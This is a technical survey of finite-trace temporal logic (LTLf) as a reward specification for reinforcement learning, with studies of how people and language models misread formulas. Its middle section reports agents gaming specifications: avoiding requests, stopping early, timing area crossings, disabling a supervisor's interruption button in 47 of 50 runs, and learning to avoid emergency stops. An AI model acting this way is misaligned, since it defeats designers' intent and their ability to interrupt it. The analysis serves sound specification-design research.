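On harder tasks, an agent can fail because it doesn't find the reward within its limited number of episodes, which has the same effect on learning as having no reward. The planners never completed sixteen courses and the car never learned to park, even though both had the automaton's memory. None of these papers tests all four combinations of memory and shaping on the same tasks, so there is no general figure for how much each contributes.

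All of this learning took place in simple simulators. The office has 108 cells, the parking lot is empty, and the party guests sit at tables whose positions the robot knows in advance. Except where classifiers were trained or symbols were learned, the labels came from the simulator's state, sometimes with artificial noise. The tasks were also short compared with real work. The Sapientino robot learned a sequence of 21 visits, but it had perfect labels and was given the automaton. Prob-IRM, which had to learn its reward machine from labels with 80% confidence, managed sequences of three, did worse at four and mostly failed at five.

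## Episodes that satisfy the formula but not the designer's intention

An agent can learn perfectly from a correct automaton and still behave in a way its designer would reject, because the automaton checks only whether the episode satisfies the formula. The table lists seven ways the office robot can do this. It uses four new propositions: "closed" (a certain door is closed), "beep" (the robot is beeping), "low" (its battery is low) and "charge" (it is charging). Unless stated otherwise, the robot receives a whole-trace reward of 1.

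| | Formula | What the designer wants | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G(r → F c) | Serve people who want coffee | ⟨{}, {}, {}⟩ satisfies it: nobody asked |
| 2 | G(not z) | Work without entering the restricted area | ⟨{}⟩ satisfies it: the robot stopped at once |
| 3 | F closed | Leave the door closed | ⟨{}, {closed}, {}⟩ satisfies it: the door is open again |
| 4 | F(p and F z) | Get permission, then enter | ⟨{p, z}⟩ satisfies it: both happened at once |
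| 5 | beep U z | Beep as a warning until entering the area | ⟨{z}⟩ satisfies it: the robot never beeped |
| 6 | G(low → X charge) | Charge straight after a low-battery warning | ⟨{}, {low}⟩ violates it: the episode stopped |
| 7 | G(not z) | Never enter the area | ⟨{}, {}⟩ satisfies it: the robot crossed between the two instants |

Trained policies have shown the behavior in the first row. The other six examples are constructed, but at least one published formula has the same flaw as the sixth.

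### Doing nothing

A conditional formula is vacuously satisfied when its condition never occurs. Suppose people are more likely to ask for coffee when the robot drives past their desks, and the robot fails to serve one request in twenty. An episode with three requests then satisfies the coffee rule with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, while an episode with none is certain to satisfy it, so a robot that maximises reward will keep away from the desks.

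Adding "and F r" makes an episode without requests a failure, even if no customer wanted anything. On busy days, the robot does best to attract one request, serve it and avoid everyone else. Rewarding each served request has the opposite problem, as the six-step comparison of reward conventions showed, because the robot solicits extra orders. It is probably better to keep the original formula and prevent the robot from influencing r. Requests should arrive whatever the robot does, and r should come from an ordering system, since a robot that only hears requests can stay out of earshot. The drawback is that the designer has to simulate realistic customers.

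*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* looked for vacuous policies in small gridworlds. In its version of FrozenLake, an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, under this formula:

F goal and G(not hole) and G(act → F reset)

Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses an "act" square and later a "reset" square, and the other avoids "act". In the paper's experiment, 50 agents trained with each of three rewards. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula at the end tended to take the second route. In 44 of their 50 runs, the reset clause was vacuous more often than the average for equally successful policies. Agents with an additional shaping reward tended to take the first route.

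Both routes earn the same reward, so this isn't quite an exploit. But someone who saw only the satisfaction rate would not know that many of these agents had never shown what they do after "act".

In the paper's Taxi task, a warning obliges the agent to revisit a maintenance location. Every trained policy avoided the warning, including those trained on the ordinary task reward, which ignores the formula, so the formula's reward is not needed to explain the avoidance. Because the agents never triggered the obligation, their perfect record on maintenance is no evidence that they would carry it out.

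Besides doing nothing, the robot can satisfy G(not z) by ending the episode early. Every non-empty prefix of a trace that satisfies the formula also satisfies it, so stopping is safe, while another step could break it. If the robot strays into the area on 1% of steps, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps safely. Given the stop action that Brafman and colleagues use for whole-trace rewards, it would stop immediately.

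Under the formula "F c and G(not z)", the robot has to keep working until its first delivery, after which it stops. But it fails whenever the coffee machine is broken, however careful it is. Removing the stop action eliminates the episodes that satisfy the formula but not the designer's intention, though something else then has to end the episode.

### Order and timing

The formula F closed stays true once the door has been closed for a single instant. A robot that needs the doorway for its deliveries would close the door once and open it again. Training can hide this problem if each episode ends as soon as the formula is true, because every training episode then ends with the door closed. The problem appears only when the robot keeps working after closing the door.

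The direct fix is F(closed and last), which on finite traces is equivalent to both G F closed and F G closed. This formula can't be decided before the last instant, so the reward comes only at the end, and an otherwise good episode fails if time runs out while someone is walking through the door. The formula "F closed and G(closed → WX closed)" avoids this dependence on timing by forbidding the robot to reopen the door, even to let someone out.

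In the fourth row, F includes the present, so permission and entry can coincide. If the episode ends at success and γ is below 1, the robot gains by stepping in just as the guard speaks. The usual repair, F(p and X F z), requires a later instant inside the area, but it still accepts ⟨{z}, {p}, {z}⟩, where the robot had already been inside without permission. A complete repair is:

((not z) U (p and not z)) and F z

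This formula is longer, and it can reject correct episodes when time steps are long. If the guard speaks and the robot then enters within one step, that step's label is {p, z} and the formula rejects the episode.

Published formulas also nest F without X. One half of the OfficeWorld formula in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* is F(coffee and F(mail and F office)), which a single label containing all three events would satisfy. This is harmless as long as the three places are in different cells. DECLARE avoids the issue by assuming exactly one task per instant. That assumption suits a log of office tasks but not the robot, which can properly deliver coffee while it is in the restricted area.

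The formula "beep U z" is true as soon as z is true. If labels belong to transitions and the robot starts at the threshold, its first move can produce ⟨{z}⟩. When beeping costs time or energy, that silent entry is the best policy. Truncated linear temporal logic, a relative of LTLf for robot tasks, has an operator that helps here. *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping* (2022) defines "φ then ψ" to require φ at least once before ψ. In LTLf this is:

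((not z) U (beep and not z)) and F z

One beep is now enough, however long the robot then takes to enter. To also require continuous beeping, the designer can write "beep and (not z) and X(beep U z)". This formula makes a robot at the threshold wait one step before entering.

### Events between instants

Suppose the restricted area is a strip 0.6 metres wide, the robot moves at one metre per second, and the labelling function checks the robot's position once per second. The robot can cross the strip between two checks. If the strip is a shortcut, a reward-maximising robot will learn to time its crossings so that z never appears in a label.

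No change to the formula can fix this, because the crossing isn't in the trace. The designer has to change the labels, and there are several ways to do it:

- **Check more often.** With ten checks per second, traces are ten times as long and every X refers to a tenth of a second. A rule such as G(r → X c) may become impossible to obey.
- **Remember what happened since the last check.** If z means "in the area at any time since the last instant", the crossing shows up. But the order of events within a step disappears, so entering before permission and entering after it can both give {p, z}.
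- **Widen the area.** With a half-metre margin on each side, reaching the real area and leaving again takes at least a second, so at least one check finds the robot in the margin or the area. The margin also closes harmless routes along the edge.

In *Temporal reasoning on incomplete paths*, Fisman and Kugler (2018) explore truth conditions for paths with missing segments. Such a semantics could help a designer who knows where the gaps are, but it can't reveal what happened in them.

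### Checking for vacuity

Engineers who verify hardware and software have long tested for vacuous satisfaction. The standard test replaces one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, the replaced part was irrelevant. Replacing c with "false" in the coffee rule gives G(r → F false), which is equivalent to G(not r). The trace ⟨{}, {}⟩ satisfies this stricter formula, so the delivery clause was irrelevant there. The trace ⟨{r}, {c}⟩ violates it, so that trace satisfies the coffee rule only because the coffee is delivered.

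*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* uses this to score a policy by the proportion of its satisfying episodes in which the chosen part did not affect whether the formula was satisfied. If the robot satisfies the coffee rule in ten episodes and seven of them contain no request, the score for c is 0.7. The paper also computes the lowest score a sufficiently successful policy could achieve. For the reset clause in FrozenLake this minimum is 0, so the environment did not force any agent to avoid "act".

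The test takes little compute on recorded episodes, but it would catch only the problems in rows 1 and 5 of the table. In row 3, replacing "closed" with "false" leaves a formula that no trace satisfies, so the test correctly reports that closing the door mattered but does not detect that the door is open at the end. Rows 2, 4 and 7 pass for the same reason. The test does not apply to row 6, where the episode does not satisfy the formula.

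The test also raises false alarms. If the robot stays out of the restricted area all day, (not z) W p is true whether or not p ever holds, yet staying out is a valid way to obey the rule. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity in a real design as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check. For branching-time logics, which describe alternative futures, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that detecting vacuity is exponentially harder than checking the formula itself, although practical algorithms exist for important fragments.

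A designer also can't easily test a formula before there is an agent. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it isn't clear how to define vacuity without a system that is meant to satisfy the formula. Whether the coffee rule is vacuous, for example, depends on whether anyone in the office drinks coffee.

Vacuity is also a separate question from whether a clause influenced training. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that weakening the clause, retraining and comparing the policies can mislead about that influence. A policy that always satisfies the full formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal for both rewards. The two training runs may therefore differ only in which of several optimal policies each happened to find.

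The paper examined 173 published specifications with 4,526 places where one could make such a change. Only 631 passed a basic screen that ruled out changes that could not support a conclusion. Comparing incompatible objectives worked better. In 50 runs of each, agents rewarded for visiting "act" learned clearly different behaviour from agents rewarded for avoiding it.

The paper's most useful advice for a designer is to add tests that force the condition to occur. For example, the robot could start some episodes with a request already pending.

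### When the episode stops too soon

In the sixth row, strong next makes a warning at the last instant a violation. If the robot knows when the episode will end, it may sit still near the end to save its battery and leave deliveries undone. With weak next, a warning at the last instant would not violate the formula, but a robot with a stop action could then avoid charging by stopping whenever the warning comes.

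A water-tank task in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* has the same flaw. A controller that switches from open to shut must stay shut for two more instants, and a matching clause covers the opposite switch:

G((open and X shut) → (X X shut and X X X shut))

A switch at either of the last two instants violates this formula, whatever the controller would have done next. Agents trained on the formula satisfied it almost every time, so they must almost never have switched that late. Using weak next on the right of the arrow would remove this side effect.

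Formulas without X can have the same problem. If a time limit ends the episode after ⟨{}, {r}⟩, the coffee rule is false, but a delivery at the next instant would have made it true. After ⟨{}, {}⟩, G(not z) is true, but the next step might have taken the robot into the area. Suppose a request arrives every ten instants and the robot always delivers three instants later. A request is then pending at three of every ten instants, so if episodes are cut off at random moments, the robot violates the coffee rule in 30% of them.

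How much the final truth value means depends on what ended the episode:

- **The agent** can end it, for instance with a stop action. A language model does this when it emits its end-of-sequence token, so the length of the episode depends on the model's own policy, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes.
- **The environment** can end it when the agent reaches a goal or fails irreversibly.
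- **A time limit or a person** can cut it off while the task could still continue.

When the agent stops or the environment ends the episode, no continuation exists, so the LTLf truth value is final. If a request is still pending, the agent is responsible if it chose to stop, but it may have been unlucky if the environment ended the episode. When a time limit cuts the episode off, the truth value depends partly on when the limit was reached.

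*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning that distinguishes termination, which depends on the state reached, from truncation, which depends on time. No reward remains after termination, but after truncation the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward the agent could still have collected from its final state.

For example, suppose the time limit cuts the episode off with a request pending, the robot estimates the value of that situation at 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The robot's last action should then be valued at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A program that treats the cut-off as termination would value it at 0, and the robot would learn to avoid requests late in the episode. The estimate has to be for the product state, since the automaton's state records whether a request is pending.

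If a time limit ends every episode and the program treats each one as truncated, the agent never receives a whole-trace reward and has nothing to learn from. The designer can then switch to prefix rewards or make the time limit part of the task, by including the remaining time in the agent's state and treating the formula's truth value at the limit as final.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which an expert could halt the agent with an emergency stop. The researchers treated each stop as a termination and set the reward for interventions to zero. The agent still learned to avoid interventions at all costs, because an ended episode yields no further reward, and its success rate collapsed. The paper recommends treating the stop as a truncation instead. The experiment didn't use LTLf, but an agent with prefix rewards would have the same incentive.

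The formula can also count an interruption as a failure. In the Safe Interruptibility task of *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, a supervisor's mechanism can stop the agent, and the agent can press a button to disable that mechanism. The formula is "F goal and G(not button)". No policy satisfies it more than half the time, presumably because interruptions keep the agent from the goal in the other half, which violates F goal. Agents pressed the button in 47 of 50 runs with the ordinary task reward, but in none of 50 with either of two rewards based on the formula. The ban on the button explains the difference, since F goal alone would reward pressing it.

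### Verdicts that allow for a continuation

Programs that monitor a running system have to give verdicts before the end, so researchers in that field have developed several ways to express what is still open. The most informative for LTLf is the set of four verdicts behind the graded rewards described earlier, which De Giacomo and colleagues adapted from work on infinite traces: a formula is true or false, either temporarily or permanently. Here is one trace with three formulas:

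| Instant | Label | F c | G(r → F c) | (not z) W p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {} | temporarily false | temporarily true | temporarily true |
| 1 | {r} | temporarily false | temporarily false | temporarily true |
| 2 | {z} | temporarily false | temporarily false | permanently false |
| 3 | {c} | permanently true | temporarily true | permanently false |

If a time limit cut the episode off after instant 1, the three formulas would be false, false and true under LTLf. Two steps later, they are true, true and false.

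An accepting state of the DFA is temporarily true if the DFA can still reach a rejecting state from it, and permanently true otherwise. A rejecting state is temporarily false if the DFA can still reach an accepting state from it, and permanently false otherwise. The monitoring paper misprints the condition for "temporarily false", requiring every reachable state to be rejecting and at least one to be accepting, but its definitions are correct.

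Monitoring each rule separately can miss a conflict between them. In the paper's example, a customer who pays for a registration must eventually get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. After a customer pays, accepts the regulations and cancels, the first rule is temporarily false and the second temporarily true, so each could still be satisfied on its own. Their conjunction is permanently false, because the customer still has to get a ticket but is no longer allowed to after cancelling. An automaton for the conjunction detects this immediately.

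In the three-valued logic LTL3, which is based on infinite continuations, the coffee rule is inconclusive whether or not a request is pending. A formula can also remain inconclusive in LTL3 when only an infinite continuation could satisfy it, even though episodes are finite. For example, the formula about endlessly alternating requests and deliveries is inconclusive after ⟨{r}⟩ in LTL3, but permanently false under the four verdicts because no finite trace satisfies it.

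Hardware engineers developed a different approach for simulations that stop early. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, by Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, defines three views of a cut-off trace. In the weak view, a formula is true if nothing has yet gone wrong with it, so obligations left unmet through "the fault of the test" do not make it false. In the strong view, it is true only if everything needed to establish it has already happened. The neutral view is the ordinary finite reading, as in LTLf. In effect, the weak view turns U into W and X into WX, while the strong view turns W into U and WX into X. Truth in the strong view implies truth in the neutral view, which implies truth in the weak view.

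| Formula and cut-off trace | Weak | LTLf | Strong | LTL3 | Four verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(r → F c) on ⟨{}⟩ | true | true | false | inconclusive | temporarily true |
| G(r → F c) on ⟨{r}⟩ | true | false | false | inconclusive | temporarily false |
| (not z) W p on ⟨{z}⟩ | false | false | false | false | permanently false |
| F c on ⟨{c}⟩ | true | true | true | true | permanently true |
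| F z and G(not z) on ⟨{}⟩ | true | false | false | false | permanently false |

In the last row, the weak view accepts a contradiction because it evaluates the two halves separately and neither has been violated yet. The four verdicts avoid this problem because they depend on which continuations exist, but computing them requires the automaton.

Which view gives a fair reward depends on whether the robot can end the episode. If a clock or a supervisor stops the robot, the weak view avoids penalising it for a request it had no time to serve. If the robot has a stop action, the weak view would fail badly, because the robot could satisfy F c just by stopping, even if c never held. A time limit doesn't fully solve this, since the robot could ignore a request made in the first minute until time ran out and still avoid a penalty.

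Language models could stall in the same way by writing until they reach their token limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes ThinkPrune, a training method that gives zero reward to any response that exceeds its limit and gradually lowers the limit so that the model learns to reason more briefly. The model therefore can't gain by failing to finish, although a response that was one line from the right answer also gets no reward.

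## How well people and language models read and write LTLf

Most of the designers in the previous section understood their formulas but overlooked an odd way of satisfying them. Designers can also misread a formula. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people who already know some temporal logic misread formulas.

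Three groups answered questions on LTLf. Two were classes taking a UK university course about agents that plan with LTLf, with 22 students in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The third was 24 people recruited around a 2023 research symposium on finite-trace logics in AI. There were five types of question, all about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Task | Students, 2023 | Students, 2024 | Symposium |
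|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why a trace violates a formula | 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Judge whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| Describe a formula in English | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 21% | 25% | 34% |
| Decide whether an equation holds in LTLf | 7% | 7% | 21% |

The two groups answered under different conditions, so the results don't show that researchers know less than their students. The students had just had lectures on both logics and answered at home. The symposium group got no explanation of LTLf and had 15 minutes, in which only ten people finished. Six of the others answered weeks later and may have been colleagues of people who attended. Each person in the symposium group also saw a random selection of the questions, such as two of the five writing tasks, so an unlucky draw could raise the rate.

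The question format also changed. In 2023 the "explain" questions were multiple choice, and respondents struggled when two options seemed to apply. The 2024 students answered in their own words, which probably accounts for much of the drop from 20% to 4%.

Another problem with the 2023 percentages is that they imply exactly 18 answers to every question, although the class had 22 respondents. If all 22 had answered every question, the 38 wrong formulas would be 17% of the total, not 21%.

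Finally, people gave one answer in LTL and one in LTLf in the describing and writing tasks, and the table counts both. The error rates of 21%, 25% and 34% therefore combine the two logics, and anyone who made the same mistake in both is counted twice.

To classify the errors, two of the researchers started from a catalogue of LTL mistakes and added categories for answers that didn't fit. They independently labelled a sample of fewer than 30 answers, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, just below the 0.8 that they call excellent. *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) contains the questions, the catalogue and the labelled answers, so anyone can recheck the labels.

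### Mistakes about the length of a trace

The most common label for the three LTLf groups was "Length", which marks answers that require too many or too few instants. It applies to 32 answers, though the paper's table gives a total of 31. Three questions show how the mistake arises.

Four descriptions of the formula "red and not X blue" resembled this one: "The first state must be red and the second state must not be blue." That is correct in LTL, where a second instant always exists. In LTLf a second instant need not exist, and the trace ⟨{red}⟩ satisfies the formula because X blue is false when nothing follows. An accurate description is "red is on now, and if there is a next instant, blue is off then".

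No finite trace with a red instant satisfies G(red → X(not red and X red)), because every red instant requires another two steps later. In LTLf, the formula is therefore equivalent to G(not red), and an agent rewarded for satisfying it would learn to keep the light off. Seven answers instead described a blinking red light. The one that the paper prints adds that the trace needs at least three states, but the one-state trace ⟨{}⟩ satisfies the formula. Replacing both X's with WX gives the blinking light the respondents described.

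**A second instant that must exist.** Respondents had to write a formula for a blue light that is on at the first instant, off at the second, and keeps alternating after that. Nine answers were of this kind:

blue and G(blue → WX(not blue and WX blue))

The weak operators let the pattern stop after any instant, which is correct for the later instants but not for the first. The trace ⟨{blue}⟩ therefore satisfies the formula even though it has no second instant at which blue could be off. Adding "and X true" fixes this by requiring a second instant. This is the most forgivable of the three mistakes, since someone could read the English as "off at the second instant, if there is one".

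In slides for the same study, Greenman and colleagues give a shorter formula that is easy to misread, "G red and WX WX(not red)". It looks contradictory, but it is contradictory only on traces of three or more instants. Traces of one or two red instants satisfy it.

### Red exactly once

The task "red is on exactly once" produced one wrong formula again and again:

F(red and X G(not red))

It requires red to be on at some instant and off at all later ones, but does not constrain the earlier ones. The catalogue calls this mistake an "implicit prefix". It appears in twenty answers from the three LTLf groups, all from ten people who made it in both logics. Four more people made it in a separate class that studied only LTL.

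The paper discusses only the missing prefix. On finite traces, the strong X causes a second error in the opposite direction. If red comes on at the last instant, X G(not red) is false, so the formula rejects a trace in which red is on exactly once. Fixing the prefix with U, as the slides do for LTL, leaves this second error in place. A correct LTLf formula needs both U and weak next:

| Trace | Red exactly once? | F(red and X G(not red)) | (not red) U (red and X G(not red)) | (not red) U (red and WX G(not red)) |
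|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨{red}, {}⟩ | yes | true | true | true |
| ⟨{red}, {red}, {}⟩ | no | **true** | false | false |
| ⟨{}, {red}⟩ | yes | **false** | **false** | true |

Suppose the designer of the office robot wants exactly one delivery and writes F(c and X G(not c)). With a whole-trace reward, a robot that delivers five cups and then idles for a step gets the reward, but a robot that delivers its only cup at the final step doesn't. If every episode ends at the first delivery, no robot can earn the reward.

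### Which mistakes are peculiar to finite traces

The earlier catalogue came from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied ordinary LTL in four rounds. They used the first, with 90 students, to find promising questions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. Writing formulas was again much harder than reading them. The three later groups got 47%, 28% and 47% of their formulas wrong, but only 23%, 15% and 24% of their descriptions.

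Fifteen students and several researchers also left out the prefix in LTL over infinite traces, when specifying a light that is on in exactly one state. They seemed to expect F to refer to the first state in which the light is red, an assumption Greenman and colleagues had already noticed in a robotics paper. So finite traces don't cause this error, although they make its consequences worse.

Two other mistakes reported in 2022 matter for task formulas. "Implicit G", the most common error in writing formulas, means leaving out a G. For example, if the coffee rule is written as r → F c, it covers only a request at the first instant. "Weak U" means reading U as W, which nine of the 11 students who reasoned aloud did when describing formulas. This confusion could lead a designer to write (not z) U p for the permission rule.

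The blinking formula appeared in both studies, so the results can be compared directly. In the 2022 study, participants wrote in eight answers that red blinks forever, overlooking that it may never come on. This misreading is slightly wrong in LTL but completely wrong in LTLf, where the formula requires that red never come on.

The 2024 catalogue has two labels for finite traces only, Length and Last, although Last describes a mistake in LTL. When respondents were asked to write "green is on in the final state" in both logics, six gave F G green for LTL. That formula is correct in LTLf, but LTL traces have no final state, so the right answer was that LTL can't express the property.

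Excluding answers that the researchers couldn't classify or that had only missing brackets or a reasonable alternative reading, the LTLf groups received 160 error labels, a fifth of them Length. Most of the errors could also have occurred in LTL. The share of Length labels depends on the questions, which the researchers chose partly to bring out differences between the logics. Still, the 2023 students had answered 92% of an LTL questionnaire correctly shortly before, so lack of practice with LTL is unlikely to explain all their errors about length.

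Both studies have narrow samples. Nearly all the students in the 2022 study took one course with one instructor, and so did both classes in the LTLf part of the 2024 study. In the 2024 study, a single researcher decided by hand which answers were correct. Respondents worked on toy panels, mostly without software that could show them counterexamples, so designers with good tools might do better. But real specifications are longer and have more propositions, which would raise the error rate.

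### Language models

A designer might prefer to describe the task in English and let a language model write the formula. Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models do this in *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One test set had 306 items derived from the 2022 user study. A model's formula counted as correct if the NuSMV model checker found it equivalent to the reference formula.

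On average across all models and prompts, 24% of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and fewer than half were valid LTL. The form of the prompt made a large difference. When the models had to build each formula as a Python object, with one constructor per operator, the two best reached just over 61%. The typical remaining error was a temporal operator in the wrong place or with the wrong scope.

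The models also had to judge whether a trace satisfies a formula. With a bare prompt, they recognised 56% of satisfying traces and 59% of violating ones, not much better than guessing. With the Python format, these figures rose to 78% and 81%. The models had little trouble with formulas containing a single F or G, but they struggled with nested operators and often misjudged X X X X F x.

These models were already old when the paper appeared, and the average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. Newer models may still make the same kinds of errors, though. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o translated 49 of 112 aerospace requirements correctly without examples. In one failure it left out an F, so an output due at some point after a mode change became due immediately. The same mistake would turn the coffee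 rule into G(r → c), which requires coffee at the same instant as the request. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) used 897 formulas to study what makes translation hard. Models failed more often when the formula needed a larger automaton or had more deeply nested operators. The length of the English sentence predicted failure less consistently. "Red is on exactly once", for instance, is only five words long but hard to formalise.

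Other recent test sets vary widely in size. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) draws on 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields and compares its own system with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) uses 15 requirements and cheaper models such as GPT-5 mini. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) supplies example traces with its sentences but generates them all from 43 templates.

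All of these tests use ordinary LTL, and scoring by LTL equivalence can't detect mistakes specific to finite traces. Suppose the reference is "red and not X blue" and a model writes "red and X(not blue)". NuSMV treats the two as equivalent, so the model gets full marks, but in LTLf only the reference is true on ⟨{red}⟩. This scoring can also wrongly reject F G c when the reference is G F c, although the two mean the same in LTLf. Danso and colleagues describe the traces in their judging task as finite, but they took the correct answers from NuSMV, which interprets formulas over infinite traces. That task therefore probably reveals little about how models handle the last instant.

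A proper LTLf score would not be hard to compute. The examiner could compile both formulas into minimal DFAs and compare the DFAs, or apply the end-marker translation to both formulas and keep using an LTL checker.

### Showing example traces

If a designer can't reliably write or read a formula, software can show examples of traces that the formula accepts and rejects. The 2024 results suggest this should help, since judging traces was the easiest task for two of the three LTLf groups and for the symposium participants, with error rates of 2% to 8%. Students in a US class new to LTL did worse, misjudging 27% and 20% of traces in two surveys.

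*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents the best test of the idea, a tool called PICK for checking formulas that a language model proposes. PICK takes several candidate formulas and finds traces that satisfy some of them but not others. It shows these traces to the user in pairs, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK drops any candidate that conflicts with two of the user's judgements. If no candidate is left, the user learns that either the request was unclear or every candidate was wrong.

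The candidates in the LTL experiment were correct and incorrect formulas that people had written in the 2022 and 2024 studies. Fifty crowdworkers, who didn't need to know LTL, worked on three tasks without seeing any formulas. They ended with the correct formula in 56% of cases, compared with 43% and 44% for the people who had written formulas for the same tasks in the two studies. Most of the advantage came from "red exactly once", the only task with a statistically significant difference. In *Eventually, Understanding*, a 2026 talk, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues report that the median user judged 13 traces for the task with nine candidates and 8 for the task with three.

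The comparison favors the tool because the crowdworkers chose from a short list that always contained the right answer, while the earlier respondents had to come up with it themselves. Also, one of the three tasks was given in 2024 only to the class that was new to LTL. A fairer test would give a second group of crowdworkers the same list without the traces, though people who can't read LTL could only guess.

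Prasad and colleagues ran such a comparison for regular expressions, with 50 programmers in each group. On one task, 22% of those who chose directly from the list were right, compared with 60% of those who judged examples with the list in view and 72% of those who judged them without it. On another, where every candidate was wrong, 26% of the direct choosers noticed, compared with 70% of the group that judged examples with the list and 66% of the group without it. A third task showed no significant difference, and on the fourth only the group without the list did significantly better than the direct choosers. So there is decent evidence that well-chosen examples help people choose between formal expressions, but weaker evidence that this carries over to temporal logic.

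Every LTL trace in these experiments looped forever, so no example could have exposed a mistake about the last instant. PICK should adapt easily to LTLf, because it needs only a language that allows "and" and "not" and in which software can test equivalence and generate examples. LTLf meets these conditions. The shortest trace that distinguishes "red and X(not blue)" from "red and not X blue" is ⟨{red}⟩, which a user could judge at a glance.

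But examples can't prove that the surviving formula is right. LTLf can describe any single trace, so for any finite set of judged traces, there is another LTLf formula that agrees with the surviving one on the whole set and differs from it only on one trace outside the set. A tool like PICK therefore relies on the right formula being among its candidates. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, by ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, investigates when a finite set of examples does identify a formula uniquely, including over finite traces.

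### Reporting the lengths that a formula accepts

Greenman and colleagues suggest that software could counter Length errors by listing the trace lengths that a formula accepts, but they didn't test this with users. A program can compute the list from the DFA with little computation by ignoring what the labels contain and recording which states the automaton could be in after one step, two steps and so on. The lists for the study's formulas give some idea of which errors this would catch.

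| What the respondent meant | Formula | Accepted lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Red first, then an instant without blue | red and not X blue | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Red blinks | G(red → X(not red and X red)) | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Blue alternates, starting on and then off | blue and G(blue → WX(not blue and WX blue)) | 1, 2, 3, … |
| Red exactly once | F(red and X G(not red)) | 2, 3, 4, … |

In the first and third rows, the 1 should alert anyone who thought a second instant was required. In the last row, the absence of a 1 reveals the problem with strong next but not the missing prefix. The list is least helpful in the second row. The 1 there would surprise a respondent who expected at least three instants, but the list doesn't show that red can never come on. To show that, the software would have to list the lengths of accepted traces that contain red, and that list would be empty. This resembles a vacuity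 check, and a designer would want it for the condition of every conditional rule.

### The LTL Tutor

Another approach is to train the designer. In *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) turned the error catalogue into a free website, the LTL Tutor. It generates a random formula, describes it in English, and asks the learner to choose the matching formula from several. The wrong options come from rules that imitate known misconceptions. For example, deleting the G from G(r → F c) gives an option that someone with the Implicit G misconception would choose. After a mistake, the learner sees the chosen formula and the correct one compared on a trace that satisfies only one of the two. After five mistakes, the tutor explains the misconception that best fits them and asks more questions about it.

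By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong, with Implicit G the most common error. These are usage figures, and the paper reports no test of what learners knew before and after using the tutor. The 2026 talk by Prasad and colleagues relates the chance of a correct answer to the number of questions a learner has answered, adjusting for the learner and the formula's difficulty. That analysis has no comparison group that didn't use the tutor, so it can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the course many users were taking.

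The tutor also covers only infinite traces, so it offers no practice with weak next or the last instant. One of its rules looks faulty even for LTL. The rule replaces "α U β" with "(α U β) and F β" to imitate Weak U. But U already requires β to come true, so the two formulas are equivalent and the rule as printed can't produce a wrong option. For LTLf, the obvious addition would be a rule that exchanges X and WX.

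### Paraphrasing the formula in English

The last aid is to translate the formula back into English and ask the designer whether it says what they meant. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, the models had to explain each formula they wrote, which helped the evaluators when a formula's intent was unclear. This doesn't test whether explanations help a designer notice errors.

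English descriptions of formulas can be wrong or hard to read. People who described formulas in the 2024 study were wrong 16% to 20% of the time, and a language model that misplaces an operator when writing a formula may well make the same mistake when explaining it. The LTL Tutor uses fixed templates instead of a language model for its English descriptions, because a wrong description would mislead learners. The templates are reliable, but their output is sometimes barely readable. For example, F(n → G z) becomes "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds".

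Everyday English also tends to obscure the most important distinction in LTLf, which is whether a next instant must exist. "Blue is off at the next instant" is a natural paraphrase of both "X(not blue)" and "not X blue". A template could keep them apart by always accounting for the end of the trace, with "there is a next instant, and blue is off then" for the first and "either the trace ends here or blue is off at the next instant" for the second.
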